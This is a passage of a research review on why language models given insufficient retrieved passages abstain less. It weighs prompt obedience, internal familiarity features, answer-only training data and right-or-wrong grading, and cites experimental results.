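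Searching repeatedly had the opposite effect. Compared with a single search, it significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations, with little change in accuracy on answerable questions. Similarly, o4-mini abstained steadily less as Xie and colleagues allowed it more searches. Later searches may add more plausible candidates, but a model might also decline less simply because it has done more work, and neither experiment separates these causes.

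A clearly false statement in the retrieved text doesn't always stop a model from abstaining. *In RAG We Trust?* altered facts in up to three passages for Llama 3.1 8B, which was told to answer only from the passages. The model abstained in 31.3% of cases when the software found nothing to alter and in 62.9% when it altered all three passages. Some passages were easier to alter than others, so the groups cover somewhat different questions and the alterations may not have caused the whole rise. More tellingly, 57.6% of the responses that repeated an altered fact also declined to commit to an answer, so a model can apparently mention a candidate answer and still abstain.

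### Obedience to the prompt

A simpler explanation for much of this evidence is that the models were following their prompts. Chen and colleagues' standard prompt ended with "Based on the context, answer concisely." A model that follows this instruction will repeat a misconception in the context, whatever it would have answered without the context. The prompts in GRAB-RAG and in Joren and colleagues' main experiment also told models to use only the supplied text. *In RAG We Trust?* interprets its own results this way, because the model was allowed to use only the false text.

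Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of instructions on five models with 100 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. Each prompt contained one sentence with a false answer. When told to use only that document, the models gave the false answer almost every time. The other version told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The published rates for that version range from 6% to 71%, but they leave out responses that gave neither the false answer nor the model's own. Adding those back gives these counts:

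| Told to use own knowledge, 100 questions | False answer | Own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The three proprietary models almost always ignored the document when told to, so their behavior under the other instruction looks much more like instruction-following than an inability to ignore the text. The two open-weight models still often gave the false answer, perhaps because the text influenced them more, or just because they follow instructions less well. The "neither" responses include other answers as well as hedges and refusals, so the counts don't measure how often any model abstained.

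Models don't need an explicit instruction to give the false answer, though. In a larger run with 450 questions, the prompt contained only the false sentence followed by the question. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still gave the false answer about 98–99% of the time, DeepSeek 96% and Llama 85%. Someone who puts a document before a question usually wants the reader to use it, so the models may have been following an implied instruction. If so, the obedience explanation is hard to distinguish from the premise that models treat supplied text as relevant.

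### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that a model will repeat a false passage when instructed to use it, so showing that it does cannot rule out either one. A better experiment would start with questions that the model declines in nearly every repeated trial without a passage. The questions could concern invented people or, as in *DeclineCraft*, facts that postdate training, so that the model can't answer from memory. Researchers would then vary the passage and the instruction separately, keeping the answer format and the permission to say "I don't know" the same throughout.

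| Instruction | Passage | If the model is obeying | If the passage overrides its doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | States a false answer | Gives the false answer | Gives the false answer |
| Use only the passage | Mentions a plausible name but does not answer the question | Declines | Gives that name |
| Use only your own knowledge | States a false answer | Declines | Gives the false answer |

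The last two rows distinguish the explanations. Adding unrelated passages would show how much of any change depends on the topic, and adding a version with no instruction about sources would show how much depends on an implied request to use the text. A model might also behave differently in the two rows, for example by following a direct false statement but ignoring a loosely related name.

Existing results give partial answers. GRAB-RAG's missing passages roughly match the second row, and the models there almost always declined, as obedience predicts. For the third row, the closest evidence is the 34 least popular subjects in Jeripity Venkata's test, which the models were least likely to know about. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini each repeated the false answer on 4 of those questions, compared with 19 for Llama and 26 for DeepSeek. But the researcher did not select questions that the models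 declined to answer closed-book, and the prompt did not offer "I don't know" as an answer.

### Internal features that govern declining

Behavior alone may not show why a model stops abstaining, so some researchers have looked inside the network. They search for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a particular kind of text. They then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the model's response changes.

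Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with known people and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated those known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

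The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Recognizing the name had apparently been enough to turn off its default of declining to answer.

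Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They sorted athletes, films, songs and cities by whether the model could recall facts about them, and found some features that were active mainly for known names and others that were active mainly for unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

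These interventions may exaggerate the features' normal role, because they push the features far beyond their usual strength. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reproduced the steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, raising abstention on unknown subjects from 33.0% to 79.0%. But setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown subjects into matched questions about known ones reproduced just 12% of the normal difference in abstention, which could also be chance.

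Che and Li had more success with a broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying it reproduced 27% of the normal difference in Gemma and 89% in Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama seems to represent familiarity in a way that can make it decline to answer. However, removing that signal from questions about unknown subjects eliminated only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong interventions, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

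None of these experiments included retrieved passages, and there appears to be no published test of the features that did, so their link to retrieval is still a hypothesis. A passage about Michael Batkin would repeat his name and give details about him, which might activate the features for known people and suppress the "can't answer" features, even if the passage never mentions a sport. This would fit the effect of relevance that Ren, Wang and colleagues found. But the features might respond only to what the model learned in training, in which case a passage would leave them unchanged.

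The closest internal evidence involving supplied text comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave models statements such as "Paris is in England" and told them either to follow or to ignore the context when asked where Paris is. In each of three model families, they found a single direction in one layer's internal activity that controls whether the model answers "England" or "France". They found it in a model trained for this task, but it also worked in versions without that training and on prompts without the instruction. Either an instruction or the passage itself could shift activity along this direction, so its existence does not show which of them leads a model to follow the text. The researchers did not measure abstention, so it is unknown whether the same direction affects a model that has no answer of its own.

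A passage might also reduce abstention by changing how the response begins. When Kazei altered Qwen3-1.7B's internal state just before its first word, most of the wrong answers began like refusals instead, but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without altering its internal state, produced complete refusals at the same rate. The opposite alteration turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. At least in this model, whether it declines depends partly on its opening words, which a passage or a required answer format could influence without changing the model's knowledge.

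Researchers could test the familiarity hypothesis with questions about invented athletes. They would ask each question alone, with an unrelated passage, and with a biography that omits the athlete's sport, and record the features and the response each time. If the model abstained less with the biography, they could keep the biography in the prompt but reset the features to the values they had when the question was asked alone. If the abstentions then returned, that would be evidence that the biography had reduced abstention by changing those features, provided that the reset values stayed within their natural range.

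## Explanation: training and scoring that reward answering

A model may also learn during training to answer too readily from insufficient passages. Developers train models on examples that pair passages and a question with a good response. If nearly all of those responses are answers rather than abstentions, the model could learn to answer whenever the prompt includes passages, whatever they contain.

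The hypothesis can explain why abstention falls when passages are added only if training favors answering more strongly when passages are present. Suppose that 20% of the closed-book examples in a training set end in "I don't know", but only 1% of the examples with passages do. A model trained on this set could learn to abstain less when it is given passages. If the share were 1% for both, the model would rarely abstain even without passages, so adding them could hardly lower the rate.

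Companies don't publish the full training data of models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, so outsiders can check only public question sets. Many of these have an answer for every question. TriviaQA contains only answerable questions (Jha, Kabra and Reddy, 2024, *Biased or Flawed?*), and the standard version of MuSiQue leaves out its unanswerable ones. Joren and colleagues' automatic rater rated the context sufficient for over 88% of HotpotQA's training questions, compared with 44% of its development and test questions. A model trained on HotpotQA would therefore rarely see insufficient passages, and when it did, the target response would still be an answer.

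SQuAD2 is an exception because it includes many unanswerable questions. Instruction tuning as a whole doesn't seem to make models abstain less, since instruction-tuned models generally declined to answer more often than their base versions. If the hypothesis is right, the cause must be the particular training examples that pair passages with questions. The hypothesis predicts that models will abstain less if they are trained only on answered questions, and more if questions they should decline are added.

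### Training only on answered questions

The first prediction held in two studies. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages and correct answers. During both training and testing, the prompt told the model to respond "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Its abstention rate with passages still fell from 11.8% to zero on MuSiQue and from 9.2% to zero on HotpotQA, while wrong answers rose by 9.2 and 12.4 percentage points, respectively. On MuSiQue, one pass through the 2,000 examples was enough to eliminate abstention.

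*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages supplied for each question. Judging from the paper's published scores, the original models abstained on 17–48% of the questions when a prompt told them to answer only if confident. After fine-tuning on answers alone, neither model abstained on more than 1.3% of any question set.

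All three models already abstained to some extent, so these experiments show how easily answer-only examples can remove that behavior, but not that such examples shaped the models' original training.

### A document memory trained on its own questions

An extreme case of one-sided training comes from research on storing long documents in less memory. As a language model reads a document, it saves numbers for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again for every question. The cache of a long document takes up a lot of memory. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that developers train to replace the full one, without changing the model.

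The training questions for a Cartridge come entirely from the document it stores. The model reads a chunk of the document and writes questions and answers about it. Software then adjusts the Cartridge until the model gives nearly the same responses with the Cartridge as it did with the chunk. One collection of ten patient records took about 131,000 question-and-answer pairs.

In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded a model with the memory of one document and asked it 50 questions about other documents from the same field, using patient records in one test and scientific papers in another. The prompt did not mention abstaining. The model abstained on at most 10% of the questions when the memory was a Cartridge. It abstained on 36–98% when given the full text of the wrong document, no document, or a cache shrunk by either of two methods that discard parts of it. Even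 the smallest difference, 5 abstentions against 18, is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two discarding methods also compress the document, so compression alone doesn't explain the result. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, because Cartridges led to far fewer abstentions than one of these methods even where the two were about equally accurate. The training questions are the more likely cause, and a related experiment supports this. Laguna and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions with an unrelated document loaded, and counted the responses that cited the document as their source. With a Cartridge made from patient records, one response quoted a sentence, supposedly from the records, that gave the Dalai Lama's birth year as 1955. The records contained no such sentence, and the correct year is 1935.

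Such responses became less common when Laguna and colleagues took as little as 1% of the training text from unrelated prompts, for which the target was the model's response without any document. The memory size and number of training steps stayed the same, so the change in examples must have caused the drop. They don't report an abstention rate for this version, so it's unclear whether the model also declined more often.

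The result with ordinary text is less favorable to the hypothesis. When the same model was given the full text of the wrong document, it abstained on over a third of the questions. Its original training evidently hadn't taught it to answer from whatever document it was given.

### Adding questions to decline

The evidence for the second prediction is more mixed. *ChatQA* (Liu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) supports it. Researchers at Nvidia trained Llama models to hold conversations about supplied documents. Annotators wrote 7,000 dialogues, averaging five questions each, and marked every part of the document relevant to each question. The researchers then deleted the marked parts, which left documents on the right topic but without the answer, and paired these with the response "Sorry. I cannot find the answer based on the context." This added 1,500 exchanges, about 4% of that dataset.

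Liu and colleagues report that this small addition made the model much better at declining and reduced its wrong answers. They describe 1,500 exchanges as a good trade-off between answerable and unanswerable questions, which suggests that more would have led the model to decline questions it could answer. The largest version built on Llama 2 handled unanswerable questions better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and scored about 3.5% below GPT-4. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the 1,500 exchanges, because the models differ in many other ways and the training mix also included SQuAD2.

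Jha and colleagues used the same idea to reduce stereotyped answers. They trained models on SQuAD2 and on TriviaQA passages from which they had removed the answer, then tested them on passages about social stereotypes. A typical question is which of two people of different nationalities is rude, when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Before this training, five open-weight models gave the requested response, "Not in background", to only 2–8% of such questions. The training reduced stereotyped answers by over 60%, although none of its examples targeted stereotypes.

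The models therefore seem to have applied what they learned from general questions to quite different ones. The fall in stereotyped answers measures abstention only indirectly, because a model could also avoid the stereotype by naming the other person. The 2–8% may also be too low, since the scoring covered only the first sentence of each response.

The Mistral experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that including some questions to decline in the training data is enough. Joren and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning after changing 400 of the 2,000 answers to "I don't know". In one version they chose these examples at random, and in the other they chose only examples with insufficient context.

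| Mistral 7B with passages | MuSiQue: correct | abstained | wrong | HotpotQA: correct | abstained | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| A fifth "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| A fifth "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

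Both versions abstained slightly more than the model trained on answers alone, but much less than the original model. Joren and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning can make Mistral abstain more but give fewer correct answers. This is true only in comparison with the answers-only version. Choosing examples by insufficient context made hardly any difference, raising abstentions from 6 to 11 on MuSiQue and from 4 to 10 on HotpotQA.

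One likely reason is that the training examples contradicted one another. By the rater's labels, about 56% of the HotpotQA questions available for training had insufficient context, or roughly 1,120 of the 2,000. Only 400 of these had the new response, so about 720 still trained the model to answer from insufficient passages. The proportions for MuSiQue were probably similar, if its training questions resembled its test questions. The ChatQA exchanges were more consistent, because the response changed only when the evidence was missing.

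The way Joren and colleagues chose a model version also worked against abstention. Training was unstable, with very different results at different points, so they kept whichever version gave the most correct answers after one or two passes through the data. Because this rule gave no credit for abstaining, they would have chosen a version that guessed correctly slightly more often over one that abstained more and gave fewer wrong answers.

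Song and colleagues had better results with Trust-Align, a set of 19,000 training examples that each contain a preferred and a rejected response. They began with about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. For the unanswerable ones, they chose documents similar to those that contained the answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original question sets and collected its mistakes, which included answering 13,067 questions it should have declined and declining 8,786 it could have answered.

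The researchers used the worst half of the faulty responses as the rejected ones and trained other models to prefer the correct response. Because the rejected responses include both kinds of error, a model can't succeed just by declining more often. For Llama 3 8B, Song and colleagues report gains in correct refusals of 24%, 48% and 46% on three question sets, relative to FRONT. FRONT is an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources but doesn't train them when to refuse, so these gains overstate what Trust-Align adds to training that already rewards declining. On one of the three sets, the score for correct answers rose for only two of nine models.

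Trust-Align differs from the Mistral experiment in its labels, its use of rejected responses and its larger number of examples, and any of these could explain its success. But rejected responses aren't essential. R-Tuning, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. It raised Llama 3 8B's abstention rate on Natural Questions from 36% to 64%. Labels that match what the model can and can't answer can evidently increase abstention more than a training set in which a fifth of the labels are poorly matched "I don't know" responses.

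### Right-or-wrong grading

Scoring can discourage abstention too. In later stages of training, software often scores a model's own responses and reinforces the better ones, and developers compare finished models by their benchmark results. Right-or-wrong grading gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argue. They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the instructions.

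The size of the deduction determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Under the minus-four scheme, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.8. For a deduction of k points, the threshold is k / (1 + k), which is 0.5 for one point and zero for no deduction.

The CalibraRL study includes a direct test of this argument, because two of its training methods differ mainly in how they score responses. One gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. The other, TruthRL, also deducts a point for a wrong answer. The published scores imply the following results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, where all methods used the same passages:

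| Training of Llama 3 8B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to answer only if confident | 27.5% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 43.6% | 0.3% | 56.1% |
| R-Tuning | 22.3% | 63.7% | 14.0% |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | 49.5% | 0.1% | 50.5% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 46.9% | 19.4% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 61.4% | 12.1% |

Right-or-wrong scoring almost eliminated abstention, while a one-point deduction for errors raised it to 47%. The pattern was similar on all three question sets, where both models left at most 0.2% of questions unanswered with right-or-wrong scoring and between 13% and 53% with TruthRL.

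The training procedure explains why the effect is so strong. For each question, the software samples several responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" and a mistake both score zero. If any response in the group is correct, abstaining scores below the average and becomes less likely. If none is correct, all the responses score the same and none is reinforced. This scoring can therefore reduce abstention but never increase it. Under TruthRL, an abstention scores above the average when the other responses are wrong, and is reinforced.

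Deducting points for wrong answers also reduces the share of correct ones. TruthRL gave 16 percentage points fewer correct answers and 31 fewer wrong ones than the model trained on right-or-wrong scores. A developer who cares only about the share of correct answers would choose right-or-wrong scoring, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. Joren and colleagues used a version of this criterion to choose between their Mistral models.

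CalibraRL refines TruthRL's scoring in two ways. It deducts more for an error if the model assigned the answer a high probability, about 1.41 points at 90% confidence and about 1.05 at 30%. It also adjusts the score for abstaining based on the results of the model's other attempts at the question. Abstaining scores about +0.44 points if five of six attempts were wrong and about −0.44 if five of six were right.

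The CalibraRL model answers 39% of the Natural Questions items and gets 69% of those right. The model trained with right-or-wrong scoring gets about 50% right when it answers everything, so CalibraRL does more than decline at random. But most of the fall in wrong answers comes from the basic deduction for wrong answers. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's share of wrong answers was 46% with right-or-wrong scoring, 20% with TruthRL and 14% with CalibraRL.

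Zhang and colleagues also report that CalibraRL reduced expected calibration error by about 31% on average across both models, though part of the reduction may come from excluding the questions the model declined to answer. The change in behavior partly carried over to new question sets. After training on TriviaQA alone, the model gave 9.7 points more correct answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions. The original model, when told to answer only if confident, gave 9.1 points more wrong answers than correct ones.

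Reasoning training may create a similar incentive, because much of it uses mathematics and science problems that have a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* found that such training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. That fits the argument about scoring but doesn't show that scoring is the cause, since reasoning training also changes the examples and the length of the responses. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B declined much more often than the standard one when the documents lacked the answer.

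### General reluctance or a response to passages

Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model might rarely abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model would abstain less with passages than without them. A model that fully adapted to such scoring would answer every question in both conditions. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every closed-book question in FreshQA, so it had not fully adapted.

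Scoring could still affect how a model responds to passages. Suppose that a model puts its chance of being right at 0.4 closed-book and 0.6 once it has received some related but insufficient passages. Whether it changes from abstaining to answering depends on the threshold it has learned:

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Closed-book (0.4) | With passages (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
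| 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| 1 | 0.5 | Abstains | Answers |
| 4 | 0.8 | Abstains | Abstains |

In this account, retrieved passages raise the model's confidence, and scoring determines whether the higher confidence leads to an answer. Measurements of confidence support such an increase only in some cases. Scoring alone could make models abstain less with passages if developers deducted points for wrong closed-book answers but not for wrong answers about documents. None of the training studies tests this.

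The training-data hypothesis can explain more directly why models abstain less with passages than without them, but most of the evidence for it doesn't compare the two conditions. Joren and colleagues tested their fine-tuned versions of Mistral only with passages, and the main comparisons in CalibraRL also supply passages for every question. The fine-tuned models might have stopped abstaining without passages too, which would mean they had learned to answer everything rather than to treat passages as a signal to answer.

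Cartridges++ is the exception, because the same model abstained on at least 36% of the questions without a document and on at most 10% with a Cartridge. Training can evidently make a model more ready to answer when given one kind of context without changing its other behavior. But the training took over 100,000 examples about a single document, and it shaped the stored memory rather than the model's response to ordinary text.

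The experiments in which random passages made models decline most questions are also hard to explain if models learn to answer whenever they are given passages. Passages in training examples are nearly always about the question, so a model might instead learn to answer when the passages match the topic and to decline when they don't. This rule fits those experiments better. A model that learned it would answer too readily from on-topic passages that lack the answer, as text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did on Natural Questions. GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B did the opposite in the same experiment, so models would have to differ in how far they had learned the rule.

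Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on training sets that vary the share of "I don't know" responses separately for closed-book questions and questions with passages, then testing every copy in both conditions. If only the overall share mattered, abstention would change by about the same amount in both. The closest existing data are Mistral's results before fine-tuning. Passages lowered its abstention on MuSiQue but not on HotpotQA, whereas a general habit of answering whenever passages are present should have lowered it on both.
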